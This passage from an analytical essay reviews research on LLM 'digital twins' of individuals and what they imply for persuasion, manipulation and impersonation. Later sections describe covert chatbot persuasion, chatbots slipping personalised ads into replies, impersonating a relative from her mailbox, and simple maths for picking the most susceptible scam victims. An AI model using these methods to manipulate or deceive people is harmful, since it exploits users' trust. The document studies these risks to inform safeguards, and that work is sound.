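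Even if twins' answers matched the pattern in people's answers perfectly, this would not show that twins decide as people do. *Plausible but Not Valid*, a 2026 audit of simulated survey respondents, compares language models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that it fits to human answers and uses to generate artificial respondents. These respondents have the right spread of answers to each question and the right rank correlations between questions. The copula would reproduce the link between refusing coffee and refusing shampoo, but it doesn't model thrift or any particular shopper.

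### Writing out how a person decides

A more direct approach is to describe the person's way of deciding in the prompt. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a language model turn survey histories from Twin-2K-500 into three profiles:

- *Background* covers who the person is and what they know and believe.
- *Decision procedure* covers how they reason, including how much they enjoy thinking and what mistakes they make on reasoning tests.
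- *Evaluation* covers what they value, including their budget and their attitudes to risk and brands.

GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini then answered 120 held-out items as each of 100 people. Forty items were decisions about whether to buy a product, and 80 came from experiments on cognitive biases. The twins were more accurate with all three profiles than with the original survey answers, by 1.27 percentage points on nano and 1.19 on mini.

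Nearly all of this improvement came from the evaluation profile, which describes what people value. Adding it to the other two profiles raised accuracy by 1.44 points on nano and 1.22 on mini. The decision procedure describes how people reason, and adding it to the other two changed accuracy by 0.59 points on nano and −0.17 on mini. Neither change was statistically significant.

The improvement barely extends beyond shopping. Adding the evaluation profile raised accuracy on purchases by 3.40 points for nano and 2.60 for mini, but lowered it by 7.35 and 11.40 points on a test of the sunk-cost effect, in which money already spent influences a decision. Purchases made up a third of the items, and when Ye and colleagues weighted the 17 tasks equally, the full set of profiles still beat the original answers for mini, but the other overall gains were no longer significant.

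This is weak evidence that people lack characteristic ways of deciding. The language model inferred each procedure from questionnaires and test scores, without a record of the person working through a decision. Its instructions also included a warning that cognitive ability doesn't reliably predict susceptibility to most of these biases, so even an accurate profile might have been little use.

### Learning the reasons behind a purchase

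Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, concentrated on the purchases. Their system learns which parts of a person's survey history matter for a decision and how they should affect it:

1. A language model reads the purchase questions, without the answers, and proposes traits that might matter. In this case it proposed six.
2. The model collects each person's survey answers that bear on each trait. The system keeps a trait only if this evidence improves predictions for a training set of 20 people and 20 products.
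3. The system compares rules for combining the remaining traits and keeps the most accurate one.

The two remaining traits, spending restraint and a preference for distinctive brands, were based on only seven survey questions. The chosen rule applies them separately. Spending restraint makes a purchase less likely in general, while brand preference matters only when the product is clearly mainstream or distinctive.

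These reasons are similar to those of the nurse and the shopkeeper. One participant disliked mainstream brands but gave mixed answers about spending. The system predicted that this participant would refuse Great Value chicken wings at $12.98 because of the brand, and the participant did refuse them. The same model predicted a purchase when it had the full survey history instead.

Deng and colleagues tested the system on 30 new people and 20 new products, using answers from two rounds of the survey. Accuracy with GPT-5.4-nano rose from 57.3 to 62.3 percent in one round and from 55.8 to 62.6 percent in the other. The larger GPT-5.4, given the full history, reached 60.5 and 60.8 percent, not significantly different from the system's results. Participants matched their own earlier answers 85.0 percent of the time.

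A control experiment suggests that knowing the person contributes only a small part of such accuracy. The researchers trained small decision trees on the training purchases, using product features and the two trait scores. The trees were 68.5 percent accurate for new people and products. With another person's trait scores, they were still 65.2 percent accurate, compared with 62.6 percent for the language model with the right person's evidence. When the trees used the seven survey answers instead of the trait scores, substituting another person's answers did not change their accuracy.

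The trees learned from human purchases, so they had an advantage in judging which products sell at which prices. But only about 3 points of their accuracy depended on having the right person's data. Deng and colleagues report no test that gave the language model the wrong person's data. Its improvement may come partly from the general advice about price and brand in its prompt.

The method didn't transfer to the cognitive-bias experiments, where none of nine proposed traits produced a detectable improvement. The purchase data also can't settle the coffee example, because each question shows one product at one price, so the data contain no comparison in which only the brand changes.

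### Describing how a novelist thinks

*Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also tested descriptions of a person's thinking, using fiction. Seven models were given the opening chapters of five new novels, by writers including Stephen King and Suzanne Collins, and asked to continue each story. The models predated the novels, so they could not have memorised the real continuations.

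The researchers compared 11 prompts. Some included measurements of the author's language, such as common words and sentence length. Some included concept mappings, metaphors a program found in the opening chapters, such as treating time as money. Others described the author's life and personality. Five literature students rated the continuations from 1 to 5 against the real text.

| Added to the prompt | Style | Narrative structure | Overall |
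|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1.70 |
| Author's life and personality | 2.40 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Language measurements | 2.60 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Concept mappings | 2.80 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Concept mappings and language measurements | 3.40 | 2.60 | 2.90 |
| All of the above | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

Combining concept mappings with language measurements worked best, while adding details about the author's life and personality worked worse than adding nothing. Structure was harder to match than style under every prompt. The researchers see this as a limit on simulating deeper thought, but a low structure score is hard to interpret because the author could have continued the story in many other ways. The mappings also came from the same book, so they may have conveyed its themes as much as the author's habits of thought.

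The selection procedure inflates all of these scores. For each prompt and novel, every model wrote ten continuations, and the researchers kept the one whose wording was closest to the real text. GPT-4 Turbo then chose the best across models for the students to rate. The experiment used five novels and models from 2024 or earlier, so it gives only tentative evidence that such descriptions help, and no evidence that they would help predict an author's decisions outside the book.

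### Training on human choices

Researchers can train a model on people's decisions instead of describing how those people decide. Ordinary chatbots may need this, because *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that training a model to be an assistant consistently makes its behaviour in experiments less like people's.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, receives a description of the experiment and a participant's choices so far, and predicts the next one. Its score is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is easier to read as a probability:

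typical probability given to the real choice = e^(−NLL)

For new participants, Centaur's negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.44 corresponds to assigning a probability of 64 percent to the choice the person made. The Llama model it was trained from had an NLL of 0.58, or 56 percent, and specialised cognitive models had 0.56, or 57 percent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well in experiments with a new cover story, an extra option or an unfamiliar subject area.

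Critics dispute whether this amounts to modelling cognition. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that predicting the next choice can be easy. Suppose a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. If she switches once in 100 choices, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated player following that rule would never switch.

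Centaur showed a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in such a task better than Llama did, but when it had to continue from its own choices, it adapted less clearly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison data in this test came from a simple learning model, not people. Namazova and colleagues found a similar gap with human data in the horizon task, where people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur did not show this effect when it generated its own choices. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in the same task, but the two groups compared different statistics. A digital twin has to answer new questions without seeing the person's answers to them, so having the model continue from its own choices is the more relevant test.

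Centaur may also predict choices without using the task it is meant to model. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks tested. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of past choices, Centaur still outperformed those models on two of the four tasks. But it predicted best with the original text, so it was using some of the information they had replaced or removed.

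*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested this more thoroughly on smaller models trained in the same way. Hiding what participants saw and the feedback they received removed 75.7 percent of what the models had gained from training and left them performing worse than chance. This is evidence against the idea that past choices alone explain the success. It is compatible with most of Liu and Ding's results, because removing the instructions left those details in place.

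A model can use the right information without processing it as a person does. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it, and that Centaur lacks basic limits of human cognition. Critics quoted by Science (2025) note that it can recall far more digits than people can. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Oh and Gobet also deny that such models are theories of cognition, but consider them useful for estimating how predictable people's choices are.

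Centaur can help researchers find an explanation for people's choices even if it doesn't contain one. For example, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple rule missed, and revised the rule to account for them. The new rule, a weighted average of two rules of thumb, fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

The more serious gap for digital twins is that Psych-101 has little information about individuals. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that it omits details such as age and personality. In the 19-study test, Centaur did worse as a twin than general-purpose models.

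### Shared dimensions plus noise

Perhaps twins lack person-specific structure because there is little of it to find. One can divide a person's answer into four parts:

answer = average answer + effect of shared traits + stable personal departure + noise

If the nurse differs only slightly from what her shared traits predict, a model that places her correctly on enough of those traits has captured nearly everything stable about her, and it would not be a flaw if her twin contained nothing else.

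This is the strongest objection to treating person-specific structure as the standard, and several results support it. Decision trees that used only patterns common to many people nearly matched the best interview twins on the General Social Survey. In the purchase study, only two traits provided useful personal evidence.

People's behaviour in different tasks also seems to share common tendencies. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected choices from about 600 people across 12 tasks involving learning, risk, categories and fairness. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict a person's choices in one task from a record of that person's choices in the same task or another. To test whether the person's own record mattered, they replaced it with someone else's or left it out.

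| Target task | Own record (NLL) | Another person's record (NLL) | No record (NLL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risk and delay | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Social decisions | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

Giving the model the right person's record made that person's actual choices about 7 percent more probable in tasks involving risk and delay, but only 0.6 percent more probable in tasks involving categories and estimates. Before each prediction, the model also received the person's earlier choices in the same task, which left less for the record to add. The gains over an earlier model were smaller on tasks absent from training. In the one task where the researchers checked, the model's predictions varied less between people than their real performance did.

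Asano and colleagues found that the model's activations contained information about tendencies such as willingness to take risks. These dimensions are shared across people, so the experiment fits the objection well. It shows that the right person's record helps, but the benefit could come entirely from information about where she falls on such traits.

The objection is less convincing if "noise" has to account for most of what twins get wrong. In the purchase study, people gave the same answer twice 85 percent of the time. If everyone has the same probability *p* of giving their usual answer to each question, then

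p² + (1 − p)² = 0.85, so p ≈ 0.92

A model that knew everyone's usual answers would be right 92 percent of the time, or 85 percent if people are fully consistent on some questions and answer others at random. The system was right 62.6 percent of the time, more than 20 points below either figure, and random answering can't explain that gap. Some people may have remembered their earlier answers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

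The missing information can be ordinary. For example, whether someone owns a dog reliably predicts whether they will buy dog food. But dog ownership is itself a shared dimension, and enough of those would single anyone out, so the objection is meaningful only if its defenders say how many shared dimensions they mean.

### Predicting a person's departures

A decisive test would fix a list of traits in advance and look at what they leave unexplained. A researcher would use other people's answers to learn how the traits predict each answer in a new domain. She would then subtract this prediction from each person's real answer on two occasions. If what is left consists of a stable departure *s* and independent noise *e*, then

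correlation between the two occasions = var(s) / (var(s) + var(e))

A correlation near zero would support the objection, because a twin would have nothing stable left to predict. If the correlation is high, a good twin should be able to predict some of the departures.

Suppose people with the nurse's trait profile usually give school spending 5 out of 7, and she gives it 2 on both occasions. A twin built from her interview should answer well below 5. A twin built from the interview of another retired nurse with the same profile should not, unless that nurse also rates school spending unusually low. Asano and colleagues did not match people on their traits before swapping their records, so their comparison can't distinguish a twin that models the individual from one that models only her trait profile.

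Twin-2K-500 already has the trait scores and repeated purchase decisions needed for a first version of this test. Testing whether the twins also capture people's reasons would require new questions. Researchers could find people with the same trait profile who refused the same product, offer each of them another brand at the same price, and check whether the twins predict who would buy it.

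## What this means for manipulation and impersonation

Suppose a campaign wants the nurse to accept the closure of a small hospital near her home, and must choose between a leaflet about patient safety and one about cost. A model of the nurse could predict which leaflet would persuade her more. Her age, politics and occupation are enough for that prediction if people who share them respond to the leaflets the same way.

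The campaign could also try dozens of arguments on a digital twin of the nurse before sending her one. To find the argument that works best on average, it needs twins that reproduce people's average reaction. Rehearsing a conversation with the nurse requires person-specific structure, because her twin must object and give way where she would.

Impersonation usually requires a model of someone other than the person being deceived. A fraudster who poses as a nurse in messages to her sister has to imitate the nurse. Her usual wording and a few facts about her may be enough for one short message. A long exchange requires more, because the sister may ask about something the nurse's old messages don't mention.

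### The value of picking the right message

For each person, let *D* be the effect of the safety leaflet minus the effect of the cost leaflet, in percentage points of support. Suppose *D* follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, and a prediction correlates with it at *r*. Sending each person the leaflet with the better predicted effect then beats picking at random by

gain = ½ × r × s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.4 × r × s

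The factor √(2/π) is the average distance from zero of a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The half is there because a random pick already gives half the people the better leaflet.

The table uses an illustrative *s* of 4 points. The last column keeps the other assumptions but makes one leaflet a point better on average, and shows the gain over sending everyone that leaflet.

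| Correlation *r* | Leaflets equally good on average | One leaflet a point better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 points | 0.04 points |
| 0.5 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |

If each point represents one person in a hundred, a gain of 0.3 points would still mean about 3,000 more supporters per million people. But when one message is clearly better overall, a weak prediction of how each person will respond helps very little, because it rarely gives good reason to send anyone the worse message.

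A correlation of 0.2 is close to the 0.197 that twins reached in the 19-study test, but the 0.197 is for survey answers. Here *r* is for responses to persuasion, which researchers have seldom tested survey twins on. A twin may correctly predict that the nurse opposes the closure without helping to predict which leaflet would change her mind.

Measuring *r* is also hard because nobody can observe how the same person would have responded to both leaflets, so researchers have to compare groups. If opinions vary by 15 points for other reasons, an experiment needs roughly 35,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.32 points. Most experiments on personalised persuasion are far smaller.

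### Experiments that isolate personal data

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages while participants waited. It tailored some messages to the participant's own traits, such as age and party, and others to traits the participant did not have. A third group got the best message GPT-4 could write without personal information. The table gives the increase in support over a control group, in percentage points.

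| Issue | Right traits | No traits | Wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Tailored messages were no more effective than the generic one, and on China and NATO they were significantly less effective. Tailoring to nine traits worked no better than tailoring to one. On NATO, though, messages tailored to the right kind of person were nearly six times as effective as messages tailored to the wrong kind.

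On average, the two kinds of tailored message raised support by about 4.0 points, 2.2 less than the generic message. Matching the message to the right person recovered only about 0.9 points of that difference. These are rough differences between uncertain averages, but they suggest that tailoring itself makes messages less persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may reduce a group such as Democrats to its most common opinion, which would produce stereotyped and off-putting messages.

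A better-known experiment seemed to find a large benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another participant in writing for ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and political affiliation. The researchers measured the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent's side after the debate.

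| Opponent | Odds compared with a human who had no personal data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2 percent figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines the effect of using personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the data. The original paper reported that difference as significant, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected increase is 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent, so the experiment does not establish that personal data helped. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited the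 81.2 percent figure as evidence that personalisation is decisive.

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, in the prompt.
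- They fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations labelled with opinions, reasons and nine demographic and political facts.
- They used the same information in a separate model that chose between possible replies.

Using personal data increased opinion change by 0.43 percentage points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of using it added more than one point. A typical conversation changed opinions by 9.4 points, so the data accounted for less than a twentieth of the effect. Instructing the model to give facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in how much they changed opinions.

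If the earlier formula applies, the 0.43 points imply that *r* × *s* is about 1.1. That could mean that people differ a lot in what persuades them and the models predicted those differences badly, or that people differ little and the models predicted those differences well. The experiment doesn't show which is true.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations instead of opinions. The trial divided participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and showed them charity appeals of at most 280 characters from GPT-4.5 and human writers. Participants could donate a ten-cent bonus. Personalised appeals did better in one of the two experiments, and appeals for the wrong group did worse in the other. Everyone in a group could get the same text, so the effect comes from traits the group shares.

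Other results are mixed. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 use different approaches to change Americans' views on immigration and schools. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that highly customised messages and conversations worked no better than one basic argument. Matz and colleagues (2024), in contrast, found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile had more influence, including on how much people would pay or donate. The evidence is also limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) includes only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

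### Why the results differ

The results disagree less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates with each kind of GPT-4 opponent, and their corrected interval includes both no benefit and a very large one. The small gain in the British experiments falls well within that interval.

Length probably matters too. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the charity appeals were the length of a social media post. Knowing which argument to use helps a persuader most when it has room for only one, because in a long conversation it can use several.

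Suppose the nurse reads both leaflets and responds only to the one that works better on her. The campaign then gets the full benefit of perfect targeting, 1.6 points in the example, without knowing anything about her. This calculation is optimistic, because real arguments may weaken or distract from each other. But it shows how a long conversation that tries many arguments could make a profile nearly redundant.

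A chatbot that starts without a profile can still form a model of the user from the conversation. Participants in the British experiments exchanged seven turns with the model on average, and many will have revealed what they believed and why. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the value of having personal information in advance, not the total value of adapting to the person.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that asking which kind of personalisation works, and by how much, is more useful than asking whether any does. This is right in principle, because a persuader with personal data could always send the generic message instead. But the results for China and NATO show that a model may use the data even when the generic message would work better.

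### Persuasion without a profile

Current models persuade very well without knowing much about their audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 about Save the Children donated on average 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

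Personal data seems to have played no part, since the published method describes instructions to provide information and mentions no profiles of the listeners. Volume set the AI apart. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and length, it performed the same as debaters who had trained against it.

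The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several explanations, including that someone who hears more arguments is more likely to hear the one that suits them, like the nurse who reads both leaflets.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points in those 45. Of 14 characteristics, only the person's initial opinion and knowledge of the issue clearly affected the lead. A profile of the listener would therefore be little help in choosing between the AI and a human debater, since the AI was the better choice for almost everyone. Profiles may be more useful for choosing between two AI-written arguments, which may be more evenly matched.

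Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as evidence that effects on attitudes can be uncorrelated with effects on behaviour. A model that predicts whose opinion will change may therefore be poor at predicting who will act.

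People in these experiments had agreed to a paid conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation changed them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

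The covert chatbot used one relevant fact about each person, their existing opinion, which is a position on a dimension shared across people. A more detailed profile could hardly have helped if the policy seldom came up. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of being covert from that of having few chances to argue, but either way it suggests that a lack of attention limits persuasion more than a lack of personal data does.

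### Rehearsing on a simulation

The third method in the British experiments was a form of rehearsal. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. If the effects of the possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the predictions correlate with them at *r*, the expected gain for one reply is

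best of 12: 1.63 × r × σ  
best of 20: 1.87 × r × σ

Increasing the number of replies from 12 to 20 adds little, but the benefit grows in proportion to how varied the replies are. Rehearsal added 2.3 points for open-weight models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which would explain the smaller gain. With rehearsal, an 8-billion-parameter model became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

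The predictor had learned from real people's reactions. With personal data, it could also have learned which approaches work on some listeners but not others. But the personalised version improved on the ordinary one by less than a point, so nearly all the benefit came from predicting what moves people in general.

Twins built from interviews could in principle do better, because they have far more information about each person. In *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Park and colleagues suggest using such twins to test reactions to new public health messages. In the original version of their study, the twins and the participants showed the same four effects across five social science experiments, and neither group showed the fifth.

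Even these average effects can mislead someone who rehearses on twins. In the 19-study test, a campaign that did so might have chosen the reminder to think about accuracy, which had no reliable effect on the real people. The framing experiment from Twin-2K-500 showed that twins are even worse at predicting which individuals will react unusually.

Researchers could test this directly by having each twin choose between two arguments, then randomly sending the real person either the twin's choice or the other one. They would not need to measure any one person's response, only the average difference between the two groups, which would be 0.8 × *r* × *s*, twice the gain over a random pick. Under the earlier assumptions, the test would need about 8,700 people per group instead of 35,000.

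### Whether weak models of individuals protect people

Current language models have poor models of individuals, but this is little reassurance because manipulation doesn't depend on good ones. Tailoring a message to its recipient adds less than a point to its persuasive effect, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is limited because the campaign still has to pay to reach people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the large effects in experiments have carried over to the real world, but successful covert campaigns would leave little public evidence, so this absence is hard to interpret.

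The contrary view is that manipulators don't need good models of individuals. The most persuasive systems relied on long conversations full of claims, and their listeners were largely unable to tell which were false. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that makes 37 checkable claims in 15 minutes can deceive people without any information about them, because few will check.

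Coarse predictions are also more useful for choosing victims than for choosing words. Suppose people's susceptibility to a scam varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a prediction correlates with it at 0.2. Picking the better of two messages gained 0.3 points with the same numbers. Contacting only the tenth of people with the highest predicted susceptibility gains

1.755 × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 1.4 points

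over contacting people at random, where 1.755 is the average position of the top tenth of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The example is again illustrative, but the advantage of more than four to one does not depend on the values of *r* and *s*, as long as they are the same in both cases. For a scam, a shared dimension such as age or a recent bereavement may be all the prediction requires.

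Personal data might also help a chatbot win people's attention, an effect that experiments can't measure when they pay people to talk. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In the study, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had a summary of the user's survey answers, some remembered earlier conversations, and some had neither. Feelings of closeness depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, but personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. If people tell a personalised chatbot more, its model of them could improve over time even if it starts out weak.

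Advertising is an obvious use, because the user has already asked for a recommendation and the chatbot doesn't have to attract their attention. Tang and Shin (2026) trained chatbots to work personalised advertising into their replies in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, and warn that companies could easily use this to manipulate people covertly. Knowing roughly what the user can afford may be enough for a chatbot to choose the product.

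The evidence on political persuasion favors the contrary view, because the effects have been large and personal profiles have contributed little to them. Poor models of individuals do limit manipulation that depends on a weakness peculiar to one person, but they offer little protection against a chatbot that simply argues at length.

### Posing as someone the target knows

The two sides in the persuasion experiments were strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, citing a study of friends who texted each other about voting. An impostor tries to exploit the trust between such people. Someone posing as the nurse may need no persuasive skill if her sister would lend her money without an argument.

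The experiments on style give only indirect evidence about whether the sister would notice the imitation. Verification software mostly rejected imitations that models wrote from a few samples, while readers often preferred fine-tuned models' imitations of novelists to imitations by human writers. But software compares texts more systematically than a relative does, and the readers did not know the novelists personally. The sister has read the nurse's messages for decades and might notice a wrong tone at once, but she might miss it if she is distracted when she reads this one.

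In debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants correctly identified GPT-4 as an AI about three times in four, but they did no better than chance at identifying human opponents. Those participants had to tell a machine from a human, whereas the sister has to judge whether the nurse wrote the message. An impostor could pass as human and still not pass as the nurse.

Her expectations also matter. Suppose one in 1,000 messages that appear to come from the nurse is fake, and some oddity of style, such as a missing "Onwards", is ten times as common in fakes as in real messages. When the sister sees the oddity,

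odds of a fake = (1 / 999) × 10 ≈ 1 in 100

The recipient would be right to assume that the nurse was in a hurry, so an imitation can fail a verification test and still succeed with her. An urgent request for money to a new account should worry her much more than the writing style, because it is far more typical of fraud.

Jamie Starbuck sent emails as his murdered wife for almost three years without using a language model. He had lived with her, so he knew facts that a stranger would have had to find. A fraudster with access to the nurse's mailbox could give a model the same kind of facts, and the model could look up a cousin's name or the date of an operation without modeling how the nurse thinks.

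The model needs person-specific structure when the sister asks for a judgement that isn't in the mailbox, such as whether to sell their mother's house. Even then, the impostor can put off answering by saying "I need time to think." A real test would, with everyone's consent, send people a mix of genuine messages from a relative and imitations. It would vary the length of the exchange and the model's access to private facts, and it would have to avoid making the recipients more suspicious than usual.

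### Safeguards

Park, the lead researcher on the Stanford twins, compares a twin to genomic data and argues that it should belong to the person it represents. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) reports that the twins are not public and that researchers must apply and give strict privacy assurances to use them. Each twin has an audit log that lets the person see what others have done with it. Participants can withdraw consent and have their twin removed everywhere it is in use. The policy brief calls for monitoring and consent more generally, and lists risks to privacy and reputation as well as excessive reliance on the twins.

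These precautions work as long as the twin stays on a system its makers control. An audit log can't record what happens to a stolen transcript, and withdrawing consent doesn't delete copies. A thief wouldn't need the transcript, since twins built from a bullet-point summary of the interview were nearly as accurate. Removing the name also offers limited protection, because language models with web search have identified some scientists from interviews about their research.

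A larger gap is that many useful models of a person can be built without her cooperation. Someone who builds a twin from the nurse's public posts or old emails never has to ask for consent or keep a log. The Stanford rules protect research participants but add no protection for the people a fraudster is most likely to copy.

The UK AI Security Institute bars the release of most transcripts from the experiments of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, partly because transcripts labelled with how much each listener's opinion changed could help train more persuasive models. In the earlier British experiments, such data made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

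Labelling messages as AI-generated appears to be less useful. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that labels do not make messages less persuasive, and an impostor would leave them off. The researchers expect platforms to rely more on authentication, which checks who controls an account rather than how its messages read. That would stop a fraudster who opens a new account in the nurse's name, but not one who has taken over her real account.
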